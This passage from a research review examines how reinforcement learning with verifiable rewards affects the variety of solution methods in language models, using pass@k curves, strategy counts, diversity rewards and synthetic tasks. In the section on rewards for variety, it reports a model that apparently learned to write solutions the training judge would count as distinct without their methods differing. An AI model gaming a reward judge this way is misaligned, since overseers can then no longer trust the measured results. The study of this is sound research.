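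Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read some of the solutions. They chose problems that a model solved on fewer than 5 percent of attempts, where luck should matter most, and looked for at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the visual tasks, they found one for 7 of 8 problems for each model.

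For AIME 2024, the researchers removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer correctly without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The pass@k curves behaved much as before. Among the hardest of these problems, they found valid reasoning from the base model on 5 of the 6 they could judge clearly, and from the trained model on 4 of 6.

These checks show that the base model's rare successes are not all luck, but half a dozen AIME problems are too few to rule out the pattern that Wen and colleagues found with a larger model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) casts doubt on their evidence, which depends on an automatic judge. This audit corrupted the reasoning in solutions and found that judges, including the one CoT-Pass@K uses, approved them about as often as before. The verdicts depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. The average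 gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K shrank from 19.7 to 4.1 points between two generations of models, as expected if CoT-Pass@K adds little once most answers are correct.

The objection is weaker for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found crossings there too. Lucky answers probably inflate the base models' scores on some mathematics tests, but they don't explain the crossings in general.

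### Agents solve some tasks always and others never

Tasks that require several actions are harder to solve by luck, and they are also less like the text that base models train on. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three sets of agent tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. The models came from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families and had 3 to 35 billion effective parameters. Each model attempted every task 128 times.

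Base models often can't produce tool calls in the required format, so Oh and colleagues gave them a simple system prompt and used a parser that tolerates more formatting errors. On one set of tasks, these changes raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15 to 49 percent. Post-trained models performed worse with the changes, so the researchers tested them with the standard setup.

The base version of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85 percent of the shopping tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56 percent. The base version overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts per task. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this took more than 128 attempts. Larger base models seem to have more tasks that they solve only rarely, so post-training can remove more of those successes.

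The share of shopping tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved on some attempts but not others fell from 87.6 to 30.0 percent. The share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0 percent, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4 to 44.0 percent. This is the same pattern as in the two-problem example, on a larger scale.

Oh and colleagues summarize the change in a single number, the sharpening tax. They start with

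S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. S(K) measures how much a model gains from retrying, relative to how often it fails on a single attempt. The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and task set.

The tax can be positive even when coverage hasn't fallen, because a model that succeeds every time also gains nothing from retrying. In the two-problem example, the tax at K = 256 is about 0.115. If training had instead raised the success rate on both problems to 90 percent, coverage would be complete, but the tax would still be about 0.111. The 36 positive results therefore show that retrying became less useful, but the pass@128 scores are needed to tell whether the model also lost the ability to solve some tasks.

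The comparison also can't isolate reinforcement learning, because the developers of these models haven't disclosed exactly how they trained them, and other stages may have contributed to the loss. For a more direct test, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had some post-training, on two small games. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. They used GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward. The scores are percentages, averaged over five runs:

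| Training | Sokoban: pass@1 | Pass@128 | FrozenLake: pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Both algorithms raised the model's accuracy but lowered its coverage by 11 to 22 points, so reinforcement learning can cause the loss by itself. During training, the adaptive version sampled at a higher temperature on tasks the model kept failing and at a lower one on tasks it had mastered. Accuracy improved in all four comparisons, and the model regained some of the lost coverage. In the FrozenLake runs with PPO, entropy also stayed much higher than with a fixed temperature.

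This is consistent with the temperature test by Yue and colleagues, who changed the temperature only after training. During training, a higher temperature can produce a rare success, which the reward then makes more likely.

### Training on problems the model already solves

The timing in the Omni-MATH table, where most of the accuracy came early and most of the loss came late, fits an explanation by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They start from how much pass@k on a problem gains when the success rate p rises slightly:

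k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

Pass@k rises with p, the chance that a single answer is correct, at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. RLVR often samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, p is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly improve pass@256, and it still concentrates probability on the answers the model already favors. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

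Eight samples give only a rough estimate of p, the probability that a single attempt solves the problem. By one calculation that allows for this, a small increase in p raises pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no successes among the eight as on a problem with one. Yet standard GRPO learns nothing from the rewards on problems with no successes.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems from MATH. Between the fifth and last epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16 to 64 percent.

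Of 976 problems from AIME 2025 and those two sets, the base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of these but did solve 38 of the other 265. Total coverage can therefore fall even when the model solves some new problems.

The evidence for gained problems is much weaker than the evidence for lost ones. A problem can appear gained or lost by chance. If a model's success rate hasn't changed and two rounds of 256 samples contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to be in either round. If there are five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the later round is only about 3 percent. Just 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it.

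In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems that it failed in all eight samples. They used a training rule that, unlike standard GRPO, still lowers the probability of wrong answers when every answer is wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder problem sets they tested. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

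They turned this into a method that gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those with four or more. On Minerva, pass@1 rose from the base model's 24.4 percent to 37.1, and pass@256 went from 80.9 to 81.1. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without this weighting, ended with a pass@256 of 72.4 percent. The new method's pass@1 was about 2 points lower than that of the most accurate alternative. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter base model and a single run per method, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

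Changing how the model explores during training can also prevent pass@k from falling at large k. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), ordinary GRPO lowered pass@128 on GSM8K from 91.4 to 88.4 percent, while a version with a different sampling scheme raised it to 92.9 percent. Both trained models beat the base model at k = 8.

These results suggest that the overall level of entropy is the wrong thing to control, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues this directly. A single entropy target applies equally to easy prompts, where concentrating probability on a good answer helps, and to prompts the model only occasionally solves, where it needs to keep its variety. On those harder prompts, a small group of samples may contain no correct answer, and training may then commit the model to a wrong one.

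### What pass@k leaves out

With independent attempts, pass@k on a problem depends only on the model's success rate per attempt. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time by one method has the same pass@k curve as a model that reaches 30 percent with ten methods. Pass@k can rise while the number of methods falls, for example when training removes two unreliable methods and perfects a third.

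A fall in pass@k is evidence against the idea that only phrasing has narrowed. If a model used the same methods in the same proportions and carried them out equally well, p would stay the same however uniform its wording became. But the fall alone doesn't show what changed. The model may have dropped the only method that worked on a problem, or it may still use that method but make more mistakes. Researchers have to examine the solutions to tell which happened.

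Pass@k also can't show whether a model pursues correct answers as an end. The prompt asks for the answer, and nothing stops the model from using its usual method. Each attempt starts afresh, so on the 128th attempt the model has no record of the previous 127 failures and can't respond to them by trying another method.

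## How many different methods remain among correct answers

Pass@k doesn't measure the number of methods a model uses, so to find out how many remain after training, researchers have to collect its correct answers to a problem, sort them by method and count the groups. The sorting is the hard part. Lee and colleagues treat two solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint. They tested whether people and models can apply this definition consistently, then used it to compare models before and after RLVR.

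### Sorting solutions by method

The test set has 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH. Two of 17 annotators, all with engineering-related degrees, labelled each pair as "same approach" or "different approach". They agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, whereas random labels would agree on about half. Agreement was 91 percent in algebra but only 67 percent in geometry and in counting and probability.

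Lee and colleagues settled the disputed pairs themselves and gave all 80 pairs to the judge, GPT-5.2, which matched the final labels on 85 percent. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed but 6 of the 16 disputed ones, so it is reliable only on clear cases. With early versions of the prompt, the judge split solutions too readily, for instance over notation or an extra verification step. The final prompt includes an instruction to merge groups whenever the difference is doubtful. This probably makes the judge miss some real differences, but the same rule applies to every model.

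Many problems have only one sensible method. Lee and colleagues therefore kept only problems for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out. About a third of the MATH training problems and nearly half of OlympiadBench passed, but only 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K did. The filter also drops problems with short solutions, which must partly explain the low GSM8K count. Still, school arithmetic seems to offer few distinct methods that training could eliminate.

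### Why word overlap and embeddings miscount

Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ, because they all restate the conditions, set up similar quantities and format the answer the same way. In the annotated set, a typical word in a solution appeared in about 61 percent of the correct solutions to that problem. The part that shows the method can be small by comparison, and word overlap and embedding distance both did worse on problems with more shared text.

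Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These local changes put two solutions with the same approach further apart than the original pairs with different approaches.

They also checked whether each measure could identify which of two sets of four solutions contained more approaches. Most did well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse when the counts were two and three, or three and four. Such measures can detect a collapse to one method but may miss the loss of one of several methods, so the embedding results for Olmo on mathematics are weak evidence about methods.

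Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, tried to fix this by having a model summarize each solution as a list of steps and comparing the embeddings of the steps. When this measure picked the most different pair of solutions to a problem, a separate judge agreed 53 percent of the time that the two used different strategies. The rate was 40 percent for pairs picked using embeddings of the whole text and 27 percent for random pairs. However, in the pairwise tests by Lee and colleagues, the step-based measure was no better than counting shared pairs of adjacent words.

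### More problems solved with fewer methods

To compare models, Lee and colleagues estimated how many approaches one should expect to see among 16 correct answers. They sampled 64 answers per problem, kept the M correct ones, had the judge sort them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, and computed

cov@16 = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

Each term is the chance that a random sample of 16 of the M answers includes approach i. The formula works like the one for pass@k, with approaches in place of successes. An approach that appears once in 64 correct answers adds 0.25 to the total.

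The measure depends on how often a model uses each approach, so it can fall even if no approach disappears. A model that splits its answers evenly between two approaches scores almost exactly 2, and one that splits them 97 to 3 scores about 1.4.

They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH for 100 steps, with ordinary GRPO and with three methods that also reward diversity. Accuracy comes from OlympiadBench, and the number of approaches from 150 of the filtered MATH problems:

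| Training | 3B: pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Approaches in 16 | 7B: pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Approaches in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO (embedding reward) | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER (wording reward) | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER (equation reward) | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

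With GRPO, both models solved more problems within 32 attempts but used fewer approaches, so a rising pass@k curve doesn't rule out a loss of variety in strategy. Removing wrong answers can't explain the drop in approaches, because the count includes only correct answers.

The result held when Lee and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. After GRPO, the model averaged 1.71 approaches, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The result also held with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, which counted 2.13 approaches before GRPO and 1.79 after. In a run of 200 steps, the number fell further, to 1.45. Pass@1 was then 31.4 percent, but pass@32 was 63.7 percent, no higher than after 100 steps.

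This evidence is limited because the two measures come from different sets of problems, and 32 attempts may be too few to reach the point where a base model overtakes its trained version. The 150 problems are also fairly easy, because every version of the smaller model had to solve each one at least 16 times in 64 attempts. The answer checker looked only at final answers, so some of the base model's extra approaches may have been bad arguments that happened to reach the right number, and losing those would matter little.

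### Counting solutions without a judge

A number puzzle called Countdown avoids the need for a judge. The player combines three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used a program to list every valid solution to each puzzle, treating reordered versions of the same expression as one. They then measured what share of the list a model found in 320 attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also tested public checkpoints of its instruction-tuned version, which another developer had trained with GRPO:

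| Checkpoint | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Valid solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO: step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO: step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO: step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO: step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

The base model found few solutions because fewer than 3 percent of its outputs were in a valid format. Training first taught it the format, which tripled the share of solutions it found. That share then fell between step 50 and step 275, though the model still found slightly more solutions at step 275 than the base model did. Pass@256 also fell, but that doesn't explain the whole decline, because on the 58 puzzles the model solved at both steps, the share of solutions it found fell from 56 to 29 percent.

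Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had lost the ability to complete the missing solutions or had just stopped starting them. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, and looked at 28 openings that had led to a solution at step 50 but never did in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the opening, as in "Let me try: 4 *", the step-275 model completed a solution with it 53 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the step-50 model. The difference is within the margin of error, so the model had kept its ability to finish these solutions but lost the tendency to begin them.

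Asking for a different method did little to bring the openings back. In a test on 100 puzzles, prompting for variety raised the share of solutions found from 11.1 to 12.5 percent, and a temperature of 1.0 raised it to 12.7 percent. Blending some of the network's later layers with their step-50 weights raised it to 15.2 percent with no loss of accuracy. This narrowing is harder to undo than the kind that can be reversed by asking for five jokes, although the model is small and may not follow such instructions well.

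Different solutions to a Countdown problem can be counted exactly, but they don't always reflect different strategies. A mathematician would hardly call 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 different methods, since trial and error leads to both. One of the word problems Zhou and Li examined comes closer to showing differences in strategy. It gives the number of cookies someone has left after a series of changes and asks how many there were the year before. The Qwen2.5-7B base model worked backward from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. A version trained directly with RLVR never did so in 64 attempts and used the same algebraic equation in 53 of them, though both methods give the right answer.

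### Whether more methods solve more problems

A model that carries out one method reliably may not need another. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving three models written plans for different approaches to each problem and sampling solutions that followed each plan. They compared equal-sized sets of solutions that covered one, two or four plans. They chose the plans at random, so the average accuracy of a single solution was the same in every set.

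| Model | Majority vote of 16: one approach (%) | Four approaches (%) | Pass@16: one approach (%) | Four approaches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.1 | 64.9 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.0 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

Variety helps here because attempts that use the same method tend to fail together. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini had to come up with its own approaches. Its pass@16 rose from 84.6 percent with one approach to 86.7 percent with four. A model also has to be able to carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve each problem by three methods and another to write up one method in three formats. The three-method copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems where the model could execute several approaches. On 30 problems whose alternatives only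 a stronger model could execute, its advantage was 3.5 points and could have been chance.

A trained model can lose approaches and still do better overall, as the GRPO models did, because it executes the remaining ones more reliably. The experiment with plans suggests it would do even better if it also kept the approaches it loses.

### Rewards for variety

The diversity-aware methods in the table of GRPO results were meant to prevent this loss. DQO gives a higher reward to a group of answers whose embeddings are far apart. DIVER gives each correct answer a bonus for sharing little wording, or few equations, with the others in its group. None of the diversity-aware methods kept the base model's variety of approaches, and over three seeds none was clearly better than plain GRPO.

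DIVER did raise the quantities it rewarded. To see where the increase came from, Lee and colleagues split the average textual distance between two answers into

TD = α · d_same + (1 − α) · d_diff

where α is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and d_same and d_diff are the average distances within and across approaches. Textual diversity can rise because answers with the same approach drift apart in wording, because answers with different approaches do, or because more pairs use different approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, the first of these supplied 80.6 percent of the gain. In the terms of the chain rule, the model had mostly gained phrasing entropy within its existing strategies. The equation reward had a similar effect, with most of the added variety appearing among solutions that shared an approach.

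Measures of surface variety can move in opposite directions. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct answers from several training methods. On AMC problems, the diversity-aware method R1-Zero-Div scored a perfect 1.00 for distinct equations, against 0.52 for GRPO, but only 0.25 for varied wording, against GRPO's 0.47. Neither score measures how many different solution methods the answers use.

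The obvious remedy is to reward different approaches directly. During training, Lee and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to group answers by approach, and gave each correct answer a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of answers in its group. Nine correct answers that share one approach receive a total bonus of 3, while nine split evenly among three approaches receive 5.2.

After this training, the model used fewer approaches than after plain GRPO. GPT-5.2's count fell 38 percent, from 2.30 in the base model to 1.43, while the Qwen judge's count fell only 18 percent, from 2.03 to 1.66. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training, but fewer within the first few steps. The model seems to have learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would count as different approaches, whether or not their methods differed. Two other versions of the bonus gave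 similar results.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar idea in *Rewarding the Rare*. Their judge also sorts the answers to a problem by strategy, but they divide each answer's advantage by a power of its group's size instead of adding a bonus. At full strength, if five correct answers use the quadratic formula and one uses factoring, each of the five counts a fifth as much as the factoring answer, so the two methods get equal weight in the update. On AIME problems, the average height of the pass@k curve up to k = 256 was 0.335 for their version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.302 for the model before this training and 0.273 after ordinary reinforcement learning. They also report that their model covered more of the strategies that human annotators had identified.

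The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Hu and colleagues used a larger judge, with 72 billion parameters, and started from a model that already had some post-training. Their main evidence is an improvement in pass@k, and the judge reward of Lee and colleagues also raised pass@k slightly, from 64.4 to 65.0 percent at k = 32. Lee and colleagues tried only one model size, so a reward from a stronger judge might do better. But the reversal between the two judges is a good reason to count strategies with a judge that wasn't used in training.

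### Keeping several methods without a diversity reward

Some training methods seem to preserve variety without measuring it. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called ROVER. It treats all possible answers to a problem as a tree in which each token leads to a new branch and each complete answer is right or wrong. The value of a token is the probability of reaching a correct answer if every token after it is chosen at random. If the value is above zero, at least one correct answer lies further along that branch, so always choosing the token with the highest value is guaranteed to reach one.

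That rule would still produce only one answer. ROVER instead samples tokens, giving higher probability to those with higher values, so that several good branches stay in use. In a toy problem with four correct three-letter strings, a standard algorithm settled on one string, while ROVER produced all four. ROVER approximates the values for a real vocabulary because they can't be computed exactly.

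The ROVER model from He and colleagues found 17 different equations for one Countdown puzzle, while a GRPO model found 3. For AIME 2024, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare pairs of correct answers, up to 32 per problem. By Claude's count, ROVER used 6.8 percent more distinct strategies than GRPO and 17.6 percent more than the average of the reinforcement learning methods they tested. ROVER was also more accurate on a single attempt.

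An advantage of 6.8 percent is modest, and it depends on how the judge divides strategies. In an example about filling a grid with digits, the judge found two strategies each for the base model and GRPO and four for ROVER. But two of ROVER's four both count the ways three digits can add up to 8, one with a formula and the other case by case. Under the judge's instructions, a different equation setup counts as a different strategy. A judge told to merge doubtful cases might have counted three.

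Training on varied examples also helps. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on Countdown puzzles with several solutions each, and it found 71 percent of the valid solutions, compared with 47 percent when the training data had only one solution per puzzle and 27 percent for the late GRPO checkpoint. The GRPO checkpoint had a higher pass@1, at 43 percent, than the model trained on several solutions, at 33 percent. Ordinary training data may offer much less variety. Ju and colleagues examined 1,600 mathematics problems, each with at least ten solutions from a public training set. For 58 percent of the problems, a judging model classified all the solutions as using essentially the same strategy.

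A model's training before RLVR also matters. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in a solution, a rough indicator of how many ways a model begins. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, it fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats when Qwen2.5-7B went straight from base model to RLVR. In Olmo 3, which had SFT and DPO first, it was 1.19 nats after SFT and 1.14 after RLVR, while pass@1 rose from 45 to 61 percent. Karouzos and colleagues also found only small changes in Olmo's reinforcement stage. These results suggest that RLVR often reduces the number of methods a model uses, but not inevitably.

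### Vision-language models and frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, the diversity of the models' reasoning fell sharply within the first 20 training steps. They interpret this as early convergence on a few strategies, which further training only refines.

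Their measure, however, is embedding distance, so the drop could partly reflect a change in wording or layout, since a model may well adopt a standard format in its first 20 steps. The accuracy figures are better evidence that something useful was lost. On six sets of mathematical image problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 40.1 percent on one attempt and 56.5 percent within four. Vision-R1, a reinforcement-trained model built on it, solved more on one attempt (49.1 percent) but fewer within four (52.8 percent). Tian and colleagues' own method groups answers by embedding, computes advantages within each group and rewards distance between groups. It reached 51.6 percent on one attempt and 58.8 percent within four, so at least some of the variety it preserved was useful.

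For much larger models, the available comparison is with people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 80 problems from American mathematics competitions and sorted the solutions on the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 strategies. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green ones. A solver can count the towers for each color of leftover cube and add 280, 420 and 560. Or the solver can put the leftover cube on top, which matches each tower with exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260.

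Yang and colleagues asked four leading models of early 2026 to solve each problem, and separately asked them to solve it using multiple distinct strategies. Two AI models coded the answers, and people settled their disagreements:

| Model | Problems solved with one answer (%) | Valid strategies | Of the 217 human strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8 | 152 | 128 |
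| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 110 | 100 |

All four models solved nearly all the problems but listed fewer strategies than the website, with the largest gaps in geometry. Together they found 175 of the website's 217 strategies, plus 50 valid ones that were not on the website. Asking again helped, but on 20 of the problems even the best model had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs.

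The human list is a demanding standard because it combines the work of many people over many years, while each model answered once per problem in the main test. A single strong student would probably fall well short of 217 too. Yang and colleagues also prompted the models for multiple strategies but not for every one they could find, so a model could stop after two or three even if it could produce more. The counts also don't show how often the models use each method by default. Yang and colleagues had no earlier checkpoints of these models to compare, so reinforcement learning may have suppressed the missing strategies, or the models may never have had them.

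## Whether training selects old strategies or builds new ones

Counting a model's methods before and after training doesn't show where the later ones came from. A model that goes from four methods to one may have kept one of the four or replaced them all with a method that the base model practically never used. According to the sharpening view, reinforcement learning only selects, moving probability onto good answers that the base model could already produce. The pass@k curves and perplexity measurements of Yue and colleagues are the best-known evidence for this view.

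### Answers that training never samples

A theoretical argument also supports sharpening. Algorithms like GRPO are on-policy, so the model learns only from answers it has just sampled. It never samples an answer to which it gives zero probability, so that answer never earns a reward. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With rewards of 1 or 0, that policy multiplies the base model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a correct answer that starts at zero probability stays there.

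But the premise almost never holds in a language model. As Wu and colleagues also point out, every token has a nonzero probability, so every finite answer does too. Real zeros appear only if the sampling program discards unlikely tokens. An answer that looks impossible in a test is usually just rare. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence.

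The same mathematics allows large gains for rare answers. As the KL penalty weakens, the factor approaches 1/c, where c is the total probability of all correct answers. If c is one in a million, the best policy makes each correct answer a million times as likely.

Training can reward a rare answer only after sampling it, but it draws more samples than a test does. Suppose a useful move appears in one solution out of 100,000. A test with 1,024 samples has a 1 percent chance of catching it, while a training run that draws a million solutions will contain about ten. The move has to be useful on many problems, because a run samples each problem far fewer than a million times. The network also uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning on one problem can raise the probability of an answer to another, even if that answer has never been sampled. The argument is therefore strict only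 for a probability of exactly zero. For a very small probability, it implies only that learning may be slow or may never start.

### A task with checkable steps

Language models train on so much text that nobody can be sure a method was absent before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial task. The task has an alphabet of 20 letters and a set of rules that each replace a string with a single letter. Suppose the rules turn *dff* into *b*, *ae* into *c*, and *bc* into *a*. The word *dffae* then shrinks to *a* in three steps: *dffae* → *bae* → *bc* → *a*.

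A model could also take compound steps. A macro step merges two consecutive steps, as in bae → a, and a parallel step carries out two independent steps at once, as in dffae → bc. A program can check every step against the rules, so it can distinguish these from invalid steps such as bae → c.

The pretraining data contained only random chains of single steps, some shrinking a word and some expanding it. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model to shrink long words to a target letter within 256 tokens. At Difficulty 1, the shortest solution in single steps fits within this limit. At Difficulty 2 it is one step too long, at Difficulty 3 two steps, and so on up to Difficulty 5. GRPO training included only Difficulties 1 to 3. The reward required a readable format and the right final letter, but it didn't require the steps to follow the rules.

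With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at Difficulty 1, 3 of 16 at Difficulty 2, 1 of 16 at Difficulty 3, and none at Difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems at Difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

The zeros partly reflect the token limit. The pretrained model may well have been able to do every step these problems need but run out of tokens. The experiment shows that the model learned through reinforcement learning to shrink words by a method that its pretraining data did not contain, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model could never have shrunk those words.

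The new method took a long time to appear. Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single steps. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, and parallel steps spread later still. A researcher who had stopped the run after a few thousand iterations would have seen only sharpening. By the end, most macro steps reused rules the model had already found at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a stable set of rules rather than guessing correctly by luck each time.

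### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers to the same prompts, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it. The gap was largest on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning produced many new steps, but most were invalid.

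A short calculation suggests why. Take a group of G answers, n of them correct, and suppose that a certain step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up GRPO's advantages over all the answers that contain the step gives

√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

so GRPO favors the step only if it is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of those two and in four of the six wrong ones. Its share is 50 percent among correct answers and 67 percent among wrong ones, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two correct answers, and the model learns to imitate the shortcut along with everything else in them. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would initially push the model in the same direction. The difference comes from learning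 over and over from small groups.

Compound steps also depended on the pretraining data. When the pretraining chains rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, the model never reliably developed compound steps. Adding more shrinking steps without placing them in a row didn't help. Reinforcement learning could compress a sequence that the model had practised in pretraining, but couldn't replace that practice.

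### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

The small model might have memorized each compound step as a fixed string of letters. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues switched to Qwen3-4B and had it simplify circuits of logic gates. SFT first taught the model made-up symbols for the gates and how to remove one gate at a time. None of the shortcuts the researchers later analyzed appeared in this stage.

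When circuits were too long to simplify gate by gate within the token limit, the fine-tuned model rarely solved them even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every step in these solutions was valid. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four shortcuts on test circuits where they would work:

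| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model had learned operations rather than specific strings. It also transferred what it had learned to X OR (Y XOR Y), which contains a part whose value never changes, as did the two shortcuts it had needed in training. It never used (X AND Y) OR X, which has no such part.

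This version is weaker evidence of a new strategy than the grammar, because Qwen3-4B was surely trained on text about Boolean algebra. GRPO may have helped it connect laws it had already learned to the made-up symbols. But the shortcut it never used is also a textbook law, which is some evidence against simple recall.

### New strategies in a narrower distribution

A model can gain a strategy while its distribution narrows. Suppose it uses four methods equally often and a fifth, compound method once in a million answers. Its strategy entropy is 2 bits. If training raises the fifth method's share to 20 percent and the other four split the rest equally, entropy rises to 2.32 bits. If training continues until the fifth method has 90 percent, with the rest still split equally, entropy falls to 0.67 bits. The model now relies on a method it almost never used before. Someone who compared only the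 starting and final entropy could easily mistake this collapse for selection among the four old methods.

### Fewer mistakes in the same steps

A model can also begin to solve new problems without any new strategy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.24 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 17 percent of the time.

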